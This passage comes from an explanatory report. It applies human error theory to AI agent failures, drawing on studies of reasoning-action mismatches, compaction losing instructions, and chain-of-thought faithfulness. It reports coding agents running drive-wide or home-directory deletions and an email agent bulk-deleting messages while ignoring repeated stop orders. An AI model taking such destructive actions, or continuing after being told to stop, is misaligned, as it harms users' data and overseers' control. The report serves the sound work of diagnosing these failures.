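Most of this evidence comes from question-answering tasks. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines an agent choosing moves to cross a nine-by-nine grid with walls, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model gpt-oss-20b received the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. It had no record of earlier moves, so each decision depended only on the current grid. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

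The researchers wanted to know whether the agent made bad moves because it misread the grid, pursued the wrong goal, or failed to act on the information it had. To estimate what information the model had, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity to predict the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. To estimate the agent's goal, they used its moves to infer a value for each state of the grid that would help explain those moves.

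The belief-action gap combines the two estimates:

```
R = max over a′ of E[ g(T(s, a′)) ]  −  E[ g(T(s, a)) ]

s     a possible state of the grid, weighted by the decoded belief
a     the move the agent made
a′    any of the four moves
T     the state that a move leads to
g     the inferred value of that state
E     the average over the possible states
```

*R* is the expected value the agent lost by not making the best move given what it appeared to believe. In an illustration by Okcu and colleagues, UP has an expected value of 3.95 and the agent moves RIGHT, worth 2.47, so *R* is 1.48. *R* is zero when no other move had a higher expected value under the decoded belief, even if that belief was false. The measure separates acting against a belief from acting on a mistaken one, much as Reason's classes separate slips from mistakes.

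The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. The probes did not decode the grid more clearly after reasoning, and their accuracy on the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1% on states held back from training. Reasoning seems to have brought the moves closer to the decoded beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

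The size of this fall is uncertain. The researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two averages do not share a fixed scale. The fitted values also predicted only 29.2% of held-back moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four moves would get 25%. The gap did fall in all three sets of decisions they checked, including one with states the probes had not seen in training. But the gap compares moves with decoded beliefs, not with the agent's written words, so it does not measure how often stated reasoning and action mismatch.

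The study's other experiments examine the text more directly. For 1,276 decisions, the researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points and made the model choose a move at each one. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the preferred move had changed six times on average before commitment. Where the text contained an identifiable announcement of the move, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

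An announcement such as "so I should go right" often came long after the model had settled on going right. The closing sentences therefore seem to record a choice already made, but the first half of the reasoning may still have produced that choice. Before the model settled on a move, 68% of the sentences were about reading the grid, compared with 29% afterwards.

To test whether the text influenced the move, the researchers paired the grid from one decision with the opening of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had moved differently. On average, the model gave a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid. Results were similar with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning. Some of the effect may come from the transplanted text describing the agent in a different position,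 which would mislead any model that relied on it more than on the grid.

Adding a single sentence could also change the agent's move. The researchers inserted a remark that, on a second look, the model's second-choice move was the correct one. The model switched to that move every time if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if the probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity instead of its text, pushing it toward a chosen move worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as an equally large push in a random direction.

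In three cases, the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers separately asked the model whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered that it was. These cases look like slips, since the information that would have prevented the error was available. However, the model may have worked out that the direction was blocked only because it was asked.

Okcu and colleagues studied one model on one grid layout, with no hidden information and no chance events. Their results show that written reasoning can strongly affect an agent's action, but they give no reason to assume the effect is as strong in a trading agent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that makes a model's reasoning affect its output more often, so the effect may differ even between two versions of one model.

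### Leaving out a cause and contradicting an action

The hint studies and the grid study concern different failures, so their seemingly opposite results need not conflict. In a typical hint study, the reasoning supports the answer but leaves out one of its causes, whereas in a mismatch the reasoning supports a different action from the one the agent took. A finding that models fail to mention hints in 11.8% of cases therefore can't be used to estimate how many mismatches are slips.

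The hint studies give some reason to doubt that written reasoning guides the action. A hint can change a model's answer without appearing in the text, and a similar unstated influence could lead an agent to buy after arguing for selling. The text's influence may also be unusually weak in the cases an investigator collects, because mismatches are by definition cases in which the action departed from the text.

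*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) counters that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. One of its tests takes cases that a hint-based measure had classed as unfaithful, replaces all the reasoning with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This definition is generous, because reasoning that was biased by the hint and led to the biased answer would pass the test without showing where the bias came from.

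For classifying a mismatch, though, the generous definition is closer to what an investigator needs. An agent's reasoning can omit important causes of its decision and still be what the agent acts from. Similarly, a shopping list doesn't explain why the shopper wants coffee, and the shopper may not know that an advertisement prompted the idea, but taking tea by accident is still a slip. A safety team looking for hidden motives would need the stricter definition. The section on checks and preventive measures covers monitoring in practice.

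An action that departs from the agent's written reasoning may still be a slip. When a person makes a slip, their intention fails to control the act on that occasion, but we still call it an intention because it guided the rest of what they were doing and would ordinarily have produced the right act. The corresponding question for an agent is whether its reasoning ordinarily controls the action at that step, which an investigator can answer by running the step many times.

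### Resampling, truncating, editing and swapping

Four tests address this question, and they are best done in the order below because each takes more preparation than the last. Resampling leaves the text unchanged, truncating only deletes from it, editing requires rewriting it, and swapping requires a suitable passage from another run. All four start from the exact input the model received, including the holdings and any earlier messages.

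When an agent's reasoning supports SELL but it writes BUY, the investigator can keep the reasoning fixed and **resample** the action, perhaps 100 times. If the model nearly always writes SELL, the original BUY was a rare departure from what the reasoning normally produces. If it nearly always writes BUY, the error is systematic and needs another explanation. The investigator can then regenerate the reasoning too, starting from different sentences. *Thought Branches* resamples at different points to find where a hint begins to affect a model's answer, and the same procedure can show where an agent becomes more likely to buy.

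A **truncation test** removes all the reasoning, then restores it one sentence at a time and asks for an action at each stage. If the proportion of BUY orders changes as sentences are restored, the text is affecting the action. The cuts should cover the whole passage, because removing only the last few sentences could have no effect even if earlier ones had determined the action. In the grid study, about half of the reasoning came after commitment. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions to find where they influence the answer most.

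An edit test changes the decisive words in the written reasoning, such as "reduce" to "increase", to see whether the action changes. A neutral edit of similar length serves as a control. It is best to change every sentence that depends on the altered words and ask for the action immediately, because a model that continues reasoning after the edit may correct the inconsistency. In that case, an unchanged action would show that the model had processed the text carefully.

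A **swap** replaces the reasoning with a passage from another run that reached a different decision. The other run should have the same holdings and news so that the passage doesn't introduce false facts. If the action follows the new passage, the reasoning has a strong influence. If the action stays the same, its cause is probably elsewhere in the input, such as an old plan or an instruction. An experiment with file locks, described in the section on lapses, uses a swap.

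The table applies these tests to the stock order, using three invented sets of results that an investigator might get. Each number is how many of 100 reruns produced a BUY order.

| Reasoning given to the model | Reasoning guides the order | Reasoning has no effect | Reasoning has the reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ending "sell 100 shares" | 6 | 92 | 93 |
| None | 70 | 94 | 55 |
| First sentence only | 58 | 93 | 52 |
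| Original, edited to "increase" and "buy" | 96 | 93 | 8 |
| Swapped, ending "buy 200 shares" | 94 | 91 | 10 |

If the reasoning guides the order, the agent almost always sells after writing that it should reduce the position, even though it usually buys when it has no reasoning. The original purchase was then one of the few exceptions, and the investigator can reasonably treat "sell 100 shares" as the intention and the BUY order as a slip. The agent's tendency to buy without reasoning is worth recording with the label because it suggests where the error came from.

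If the reasoning has no effect, the agent buys no matter what the text contains. The investigator should not call the order a slip, because the written decision was not an intention that the order failed to carry out. The investigator also should not call it a mistake based on the written argument, because that argument did not produce the order. The investigator can look for another cause in the rest of the input. If there is none, the case belongs with those that fit none of the three classes.

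Resampling alone cannot distinguish a reverse effect from no effect. Rerunning the order with the original reasoning gives 93 purchases when the effect is reversed and 92 when the reasoning has no effect. Only the edit and the swap show that the agent is following its reasoning but consistently choosing the opposite side. It may have misunderstood the order format, for example by taking "side" to mean the other party's side of the trade. That would be a mistake about a rule, which a clearer description of the field might correct.

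Results will often be mixed. If the number of shares changes with the text but the side (buy or sell) does not, the investigator should record that the reasoning guided only the size of the order. A moderate shift, say from 70 purchases to 45, means the reasoning influences the order but does not control it, and the label "slip" should then be provisional.

These tests measure what the model tends to do at a given step, and cannot recover what happened in the original run. Cutting off the reasoning and demanding an order also puts the model in a situation it may never encounter in normal use. Three of the tests require changing the model's reasoning, which an outside investigator may not be able to do. An investigator who can only rerun the whole step can still count how often the stated decision and the order agree. Frequent agreement is weaker evidence than a successful edit or swap, because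 a strong tendency to sell could produce both the written decision and the order without either affecting the other.

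## Identifying slips such as sign flips and wrong targets

When reruns show that an agent's reasoning ordinarily guides its action, a mismatch may be a slip. An investigator can call it one when four conditions hold:

1. The stated decision was correct, in that it suited the agent's goal given the information the agent had.
2. There is evidence that the stated decision guided the action.
3. The model's own output differs from the decision, for example in its object or direction.
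4. The harness carried out that output faithfully.

A slip differs from a mistake in that the agent's decision was correct, although a single order can contain both errors. Evidence that the decision guided the action is the hardest to get, because it usually requires rerunning the agent, and published incidents rarely include reruns. "Apparent slip" is a fair label for a case that meets the other conditions but lacks this evidence.

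"Sign flip" and "wrong target" only describe how an action differs from the decision. A slip can produce either one, but so can a mistake or a faulty harness.

### Human slips and possible agent counterparts

In a description error, a person does the right thing to the wrong object because they specified the object too loosely. People often make this error with rows of identical switches. Similarly, an agent might decide to "edit the config file" and edit the production configuration instead of the test one, or click the wrong one of two buttons marked Save. The cause may be partly the same as in people, since a phrase that fits two files doesn't specify which one to edit. To test this, an investigator can put the full path into the stated decision and rerun the step. If the errors stop, the loose description probably caused them. If the agent had already written the full path and still opened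 the other file, the error looks like a description error but has a different cause.

A reversal exchanges two objects. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* illustrates it with a story from the *Spectator* of 1711. Will Honeycombe, out walking by the Thames, picks up an odd pebble to give to a friend. A little later he takes out his watch to tell his companion the time. He then throws the watch into the river and puts the pebble in his watch pocket. (The story fits imperfectly, since Will had never planned to throw the pebble away.)

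Swapped arguments are the obvious agent counterpart of reversals. An agent that means to restore a database with `cp backup.db live.db` but runs `cp live.db backup.db` overwrites the backup instead. A swap can also cause a sign flip, as when exchanging the "from" and "to" currencies turns a sale of euros into a purchase. Reason attributes reversals to interference between elements of a task. Something similar might happen in a model that has just written both file names, because either name is a plausible first argument. But an agent that swaps them every time has probably misunderstood the command, which would be a mistake rather than a slip.

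In a strong habit intrusion, a person carries out an intact sequence of actions from another activity, usually one they have done recently and often in similar surroundings. One of Reason's examples is a library user who pulled out a wallet at the exit turnstile, knowing there was nothing to pay. Similarly, a coding agent might decide to push its changes to a review branch and then run the more usual `git push origin main`. Reason expects these intrusions when a new goal requires a departure from routine. This is easy to test on agents by giving them matched tasks with common and uncommon targets. If frequency is the cause, the agent should replace uncommon targets with common ones more often than the reverse. The explanation for humans also involves distraction, which has no clear equivalent in an agent's log.

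Perseveration is the inappropriate repetition of something that came earlier. In *CLQT*, a benchmark for agents that manage investment portfolios, Qu and Chen (2026) describe how qwen3-235b kept calling the same analysis tools, with almost empty output, until it reached its 32,000-token limit. It never completed more than 10 of the 26 trading rounds in seven attempts. It completed every round with the same tools and limit when a single agent ran the whole process instead of a committee.

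This looks like perseveration, but there is no evidence that the model had decided to move on, so it fails the third condition. A repeated step can also be a lapse, as when someone loses their place after an interruption. It is a slip only if the agent had decided on a different step. The mechanism could still resemble the human one, because a model predicts its next output from text that includes its own earlier calls. Removing some of those calls from the input would show whether they encourage the repetition.

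A mode error is an action that would have been right if the device had been in another state, such as typing a sentence into an editor that is waiting for commands. An agent might run a clean-up command in the wrong directory, or send a test update to a live database. It may have little information about its current state. For example, some harnesses keep the working directory from one command to the next, while others reset it.

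Norman counts mode errors as slips, but under Reason's questions, an agent that wrongly believes it is in the test environment and acts on that belief has made a mistake. If it had the right information and lost it, the error is a lapse. The error is a slip in the narrower sense used here only if the agent correctly identified the environment, decided what to do there, and then acted in another one.

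### Possible causes in models

Some slips come from random sampling, which has no obvious human equivalent. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after writing "sell 100 shares" the model gives SELL a probability of 99% and BUY 1%. On average, one order in 100 will then go the wrong way through chance alone, and an agent that places 200 such orders has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong. As in the alert-sorting experiment, the risk is greater when the options are close, such as two similar file names at 55% and 45%. Sign flips may be especially likely to happen this way, because the direction of an order depends on a single word.

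An investigator can rerun the step with the temperature set to zero, which makes the software choose the most likely token each time. If the agent still writes BUY, then BUY is the model's top-ranked choice, and random sampling doesn't explain the error. Results may vary even at this setting. Qu and Chen cite a benchmark, AlphaForgeBench, in which trading agents flipped between actions under deterministic settings.

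Slips can also occur when an agent converts words into coordinates or identifiers. To carry out "tap the search icon", for example, the agent may have to output a pair of numbers. With an account number or a long file path, one wrong character can point to another real account or file. If the agent makes fewer errors when it can choose from a list of labelled buttons, the conversion probably caused the errors.

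An agent may also slip toward the action it outputs most often. In the invented reruns, the trading agent bought 70% of the time when it had no reasoning to follow, so a slip toward BUY would be unsurprising. If this bias causes the errors, the share of sell decisions that end in purchases should be larger than the share of buy decisions that end in sales. If the two shares are equal, the bias does not explain the errors.

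### Correct reasoning and wrong actions on mobile phones

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* examines how agents turn their stated reasoning into actions. The agents receive a screenshot and an instruction, write out their reasoning, and tap, scroll, type or press a key. The researchers tested six versions of three open agent families (AgentCPM-GUI, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl) on three benchmarks with 19,401 steps in total. Each step had a reference action, so the researchers could score the reasoning and the action separately.

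*Exact Match* is the share of steps in which the agent's action matches the reference in both type and parameters. *Ground-Truth Alignment* is the share in which the action implied by the reasoning matches the reference. Together, these two comparisons sort every step into one of four quadrants. The table shows the results, calculated from the published rates, for two agents on CAGUI, a benchmark of Chinese apps.

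| Reasoning | Action | Quadrant | GUI-Owl-7B | AgentCPM-GUI-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Ideal | 58% | 83% |
| Correct | Wrong | Execution gap | 22% | 2% |
| Wrong | Correct | Reasoning gap | 3% | 8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong | 17% | 7% |

GUI-Owl-7B reasoned correctly in 80% of steps and acted correctly in 61%. When its reasoning was correct, its action was wrong 27% of the time. The published gaps understate how often a wrong action follows correct reasoning because they are shares of all steps, rather than only those with correct reasoning.

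Reasoning accuracy exceeded action accuracy in 14 of the 18 model-benchmark pairs. Since both metrics include the ideal steps, execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps in those pairs. Across all 18, execution gaps ranged from 2.3% to 21.8% of steps. On CAGUI, they were largest for GUI-Owl and smallest for AgentCPM-GUI, whose developers had trained it on Chinese apps. The researchers infer that agents have trouble connecting correct reasoning to unfamiliar screens.

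In the other four pairs, the actions were more accurate than the reasoning. The researchers suggest that these agents had learned shortcuts from screens to actions during training and were ignoring their written reasoning. This resembles a strong habit intrusion, except that the habit led to the right action. If an agent acts this way, its action also fails the second condition for a slip, because its reasoning is not guiding it.

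The problem persisted in larger models. The researchers compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl, another of the benchmarks. They report that the gaps shrank steadily with size but that execution gaps were still above 10% at 72 billion. However, their full results put two 7-billion-parameter versions at about 9.2% on the same benchmark, lower than the 72-billion model, which doesn't fit a steady decline. The evidence that the gap persists in large models is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular trend.

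The reasoning scores came from AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which was also one of the tested agents. The researchers gave it each passage of reasoning, with the screenshot and any history, and had it predict the action that the passage implied. It was much better than GUI-Owl-7B at acting on Chinese apps, with 91% of its actions correct. If GUI-Owl's reasoning was vague, the evaluator could have found the right button from the screenshot and scored the reasoning as more precise than it was. This may account for some of GUI-Owl's large execution gap.

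To check the evaluator, the researchers sampled 1,800 items and had two people label each one. They dropped any item that the two labelled differently or that either found undecidable, which left 1,431. On these clearer items, the evaluator matched the human label between 77% and 94% of the time, depending on the agent and benchmark. Dropping items affects only this check, since the main rates cover the full benchmarks. But the evaluator's errors are large compared with many of the gaps. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, it failed to match the human label on 21% of the checked items, about the same as the execution gap.

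Strict matching can also create a gap where the difference hardly matters. In one example, an agent looking for podcasts in the *New York Times* app wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, but it pressed the phone's back key, which was the reference action. The researchers counted this as a reasoning gap, although either action might have taken the agent back a page.

Most of these rates are well above those of the poker agents, which contradicted an explicit decision less than 2% of the time. The poker agents only had to repeat a labelled decision, whereas the phone agents had to find a position on a screen, sometimes in an app unlike those they had trained on. The phone study also relied on a model to interpret free text.

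The two studies also count different things. An execution gap requires correct reasoning, so it excludes cases in which an agent decided on the wrong button and then hit a different wrong button. The researchers did not test whether the reasoning guided the action in the remaining cases, so it is unknown how many execution gaps are slips. They are still good places to look for slips.

### A Tesla holding that grew after a recommendation to cut it

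Qu and Chen's portfolio benchmark contains an apparent sign flip. They used a separate language model as a judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each portfolio followed from the analysis behind it. According to the judge's critique of one portfolio, the analysis had called for reducing Tesla, but Tesla's weight rose by 1.7%.

A holding's weight is its share of the whole portfolio, so it also depends on the other holdings. If an agent's chosen weights add up to less than 100%, software may scale them all up, and Tesla's weight could rise even though the agent had cut it.

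The size of the rise makes scaling an unlikely explanation. Portfolios in the benchmark started with about 14 equal holdings, or roughly 7.1% each. Suppose the agent cut Tesla from 7.1% to 6.1% and it ended at 8.8%. Scaling could explain this only if the agent's weights added up to about 69%, leaving almost a third of the money unassigned. The benchmark also requires the agent's adjustments to cancel out, so they should not leave a shortfall that large. If the judge meant that Tesla's weight rose by 1.7% of its previous value, the rise was only about 0.12 percentage points, and a much smaller correction would be enough to explain it.

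Other parts of the software could have raised the weight. An optimiser proposes a portfolio, the agent adjusts it, and a program then changes the result to meet limits on the holdings. Qu and Chen explain that the judge scored the portfolio after these changes. The table shows three invented ways to reach the same final weight.

| | Optimiser raises Tesla | Limits raise Tesla | Agent raises Tesla |
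|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Optimiser's change | +3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's adjustment | −1.3 | −1.0 | +1.7 |
| Change to satisfy limits | 0 | +2.7 | 0 |
| Final weight | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

In the first two columns, the agent followed the recommendation to reduce Tesla, but the software's effect outweighed the agent's reduction. The agent itself moved Tesla in the wrong direction only in the last column. The benchmark stores the agent's adjustment before and after the limits apply, so its records could show which case occurred, but the published comment gives only the 1.7%. That figure could even be the agent's own adjustment, because the judge had also received the proposed changes.

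Even if the agent made the increase itself, that would not establish a slip. In one of the benchmark's two setups, different agents handle research, analysis and portfolio management. If the analyst recommended selling Tesla and the portfolio manager disagreed, the increase was what the manager intended. An investigator would need the manager's own stated decision and evidence that this decision guided the adjustment.

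Qu and Chen found five recurring patterns behind the judge's low scores, which averaged 2.1 out of 5 over a simulated year. One of these patterns was contradiction between analysis and trade. Qu and Chen attribute some of the inconsistency to the optimiser and the limits, so the average can't be used to estimate how often agents make slips. The Tesla case is best recorded as an unexplained contradiction between analysis and portfolio.

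### A deletion that hit the whole drive

In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, a post on the support forum for the code editor Cursor, a user reported that its AI agent had erased most of a drive. The editor's build dated from January 2026, and the model was GPT-5.2-High. Afterwards, the agent explained that it had been trying to remove a folder named US, which it had created by accident. It gave this command:

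```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q "US""
```

On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The command names the US folder, but the agent reported that the log showed attempts to delete folders at the root of the D: drive, including the Recycle Bin.

Cursor's staff explained a similar loss in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*. The agent had used PowerShell to pass a command to cmd.exe, another Windows command program that treats quotation marks differently. It had put a backslash before each inner quotation mark to mark it as part of the command. This broke the path, and the deletion spread beyond the intended folder. A backslash on its own stands for the root of the current drive, so a small quoting error can extend a deletion to the whole drive. The command in the D: drive post has no backslashes, although the forum's formatting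 may have removed them.

The stated decision to remove a stray folder seems reasonable. But the D: drive post contains only the agent's later explanation, and models' explanations of their actions can be unreliable. The C: drive case has better evidence of the agent's intent. According to Cursor's staff, a screenshot of the agent's thinking shows that it suspected a build folder had not been fully cleared, then issued the delete commands.

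The name US in the D: drive command suggests that the decision guided what the model wrote, though nobody reran the step. It is harder to tell whether the model's output differed from the decision, because a person reading the command would see the right folder, but Windows evidently acted on a different path. The raw tool call would show whether the faulty quotation marks came from the model or from Cursor's software.

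A model may not have made a slip even if it wrote the faulty command. *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash* and *Agent wiped D* describe the same quoting failure. The models in these reports and the C: drive case included Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.6. Cursor's staff call the failure a bug they are tracking. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's Antigravity editor posted an agent's admission that it had run `rmdir /s /q \`, which targets the root directly.

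An error that recurs across models could come from following a wrong rule about quotation marks, which would make it a mistake rather than a slip. A handful of complaints can't establish this, because users don't report the deletions that go right. An investigator could test it by giving the agent the same task 100 times on a disposable machine. If the agent got the quoting wrong in most runs, that would point to a mistake, while one or two failures would point to a slip. Until someone runs this test, the most accurate label is "wrong target, cause unresolved."

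In two other incidents, the wrong target is plain in the command itself. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how the coding agent Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three items look like project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. The AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* page records a user's report that the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\` while trying to clear a project cache. Both commands explicitly name the wrong target, so neither deletion needs a quoting error to explain it.

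The extra item in the Mac command looks like a slip, but the quotation includes none of the agent's earlier reasoning. The project might have contained a folder actually named `~`. If the agent wanted to delete that folder and did not know that the shell expands `~/` to the home directory, it could have written the same command.

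## Identifying lapses, where an instruction or fact is lost before the action

In a slip, the log shows a correct decision next to a different action. A lapse is harder to spot, because the agent's last few sentences may agree with what it did. Suppose the owner of the trading account tells the agent in the morning to buy no more of stock 0417 until the earnings report is out, and the agent replies that it will wait. Three hours later it writes, "The price has dipped. Decision: buy 100 shares," and buys them. The order matches the decision but contradicts what the agent wrote that morning, so an investigator who reads only the final step will miss the mismatch.

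To call the purchase a lapse, the investigator needs evidence that the agent once had the instruction, that the instruction still applied, and that it did not influence the purchase. The investigator also needs evidence that the agent would have waited if it had not lost the instruction, since an agent can lose an instruction it would have ignored anyway.

### What forgetting can mean for an agent

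Within a task, a language model has only the information that the harness puts in its prompt. When the history outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), most harnesses use *compaction*. The harness has a model summarise the work so far, then discards the original messages and continues from the summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent loses it unless a copy exists elsewhere, such as in a file.

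An instruction can also stay in the prompt and have no effect. In *TriggerBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would bring up an earlier fact when it became relevant. In one scenario, a user puts a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and later announces that they have arrived. GPT-4o, an older model, answered direct questions about such facts correctly at least 98% of the time in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. But the share of facts it mentioned unprompted fell from over 90% to under 40% as the conversations grew longer. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort still mentioned 93% unprompted at 40,000 tokens, but it also gave needless reminders in most of the cases where the risk had already passed.

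The effect also occurs with explicit instructions. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), compliance with formatting instructions fell by 2–21% when models had to solve another task in the same response. Compliance fell most for instructions about how to end the response.

A third possibility is that the agent relies on a note that was correct when it wrote it but is now out of date.

*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* divides human memory failures into three stages. In an input failure, the person never takes the information in, like someone in the shower who can't remember whether they have already used shampoo. In a storage failure, the information fades or other material interferes with it, and forgotten intentions are perhaps the most common example. In a retrieval failure, the person knows something, such as the name of a friend they are introducing, but can't recall it when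 needed. The table matches these stages to failures that can occur in an agent.

| What happened | Closest human failure | Lapse in Reason's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent kept no record of a completed step and repeated it | Input | Yes |
| The agent's summary left out an instruction | Storage | Yes |
| The instruction was in the prompt but had no effect | Retrieval | Yes, if a reminder would have changed the action |
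| A note was out of date, and the prompt contained news of the change | Retrieval | Yes, if the agent overlooked the news |
| A note was out of date, and the agent had no way of knowing | None | No, because the agent acted as planned on a false belief |

If faulty code deleted the text, as in the Claude Code bug described earlier, the fault lies in the harness and the human error classes don't apply to the agent.

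### Instructions that disappear from summaries

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appeared once, in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the harness's instructions were to keep important constraints in the summary. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that disappears is unlikely to return. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

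The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept 81% of users' instructions overall, but lost about 6% of the instructions describing features to build and about 36% of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover the features from its own files, whereas an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

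A rule's absence from a summary does not prove that losing it caused a violation. In the rebuilding task, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so a lost rule could not have started the cheating. Salle and colleagues point out that causation may even run the other way, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to include it in a summary.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the causal link directly. Each of seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did other work, and then received a request that conflicted with the rule. The models never broke the rule when the full history was in the prompt, but did so in 30% of runs after the history was compacted into a summary. Chen used very short summaries, so this rate may not apply to ordinary use.

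Chen then edited a summary given to one of the models, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen removed it from the summary, and in none when Chen restored it to the same summary. The model also followed the rule in a long history without compaction, so the length of the history did not cause the violations. This is the edit test from earlier, applied to the agent's memory instead of its reasoning. It is strong evidence of a lapse because only the presence of the rule changed.

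How often a model broke the rules also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek's model.

### File locks that change during the task

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) designed a task in which the full history of events stays in the prompt, so missing text cannot explain any forgetting. An agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It gives one command per turn, for up to eight turns.

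The opening message lists which files are locked. Three times in each run (after commands two, four and six), a background job toggles the lock on a randomly chosen file. The job reports which file it toggled but not whether that file is now locked. If `beta.log` starts unlocked and is toggled twice, it ends up unlocked again. The agent can work out the state of every file from the history, or use a turn to check one.

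The researchers tested two small open models, each with and without reasoning before its commands. They measured the violation rate, meaning attempts to move or delete a locked file as a share of all attempts that would have succeeded on an unlocked one. Qwen3-8B's rate was 22.8% without reasoning and 1.4% to 2.3% with it, depending on how much earlier text remained in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B's rate was 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

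Nearly all of this benefit came from reasoning at the current step. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at every turn, keeping its old reasoning in the prompt lowered the rate only from 1.9% to 1.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping old reasoning helped more in runs of sixteen turns with seven toggles, where it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

**Out-of-date notes.** An agent can also keep following its notes after they stop being accurate. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 points at which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and they then announced a toggle that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed the notes. The notes had helped the agent while they were accurate.

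*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents' long-term memory. After facts reversed, agents whose memory stores only added entries performed worse than agents with no memory. Withdrawing the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate.

Fresh reasoning reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases, while Qwen3.5-9B did so in only one and often checked the file first. In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's errors, the same file had also changed earlier in the run, and the agent wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. Eleven of these errors look more like mistakes than lapses, because the agent mentioned both changes, writing that the file had been toggled "again", but worked out the result incorrectly. In the other ten, the agent's reasoning did not clearly separate the two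 changes, so it may have lost track of one.

To make the events easier to tell apart, the researchers labelled each announcement with its position, such as "Event after command 4", and added a sentence explaining that each was a separate event. The labels did not reveal whether any file was locked. In a new run of the same 75 cases, the labels cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13. They had no clear effect when the agent did not reason, which suggests that they helped it count the toggles.

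**Reasoning from another history.** In a swap like the one described earlier, the researchers created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started locked, and gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other version. With the reasoning it had written for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 pairs, although the prompt still showed that the file was locked. Qwen3.5-9B did the same in 41 of 104 pairs.

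In a second set of pairs, the file's lock had changed once since the start. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B in this set.

**Information in view but not used.** In the ordinary runs without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 log-file violations involved a file whose latest written status, "locked", was still correct, so out-of-date values were not the main problem. In a separate test, placing an accurate table of every file's status right before the command lowered the agent's violation rate from 49% to 32%, compared with 6% when it used its own reasoning. Reasoning seems to help the agent both work out a file's status and connect that status to what it should do.

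Finding the correct information in the prompt doesn't rule out a lapse-like error, because the agent may have followed an older value or failed to use the current one. The evidence comes from two small models from one developer, tested in a simple environment, so the rates may not apply to larger agents.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real email inbox. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue recalls asking the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and telling it "don't action until I tell you to." The same setup had worked on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

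Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to delete old emails in bulk. Yue asked what it was doing, then told it "Do not do that" and sent two more messages telling it to stop, but the commands continued. Yue couldn't stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

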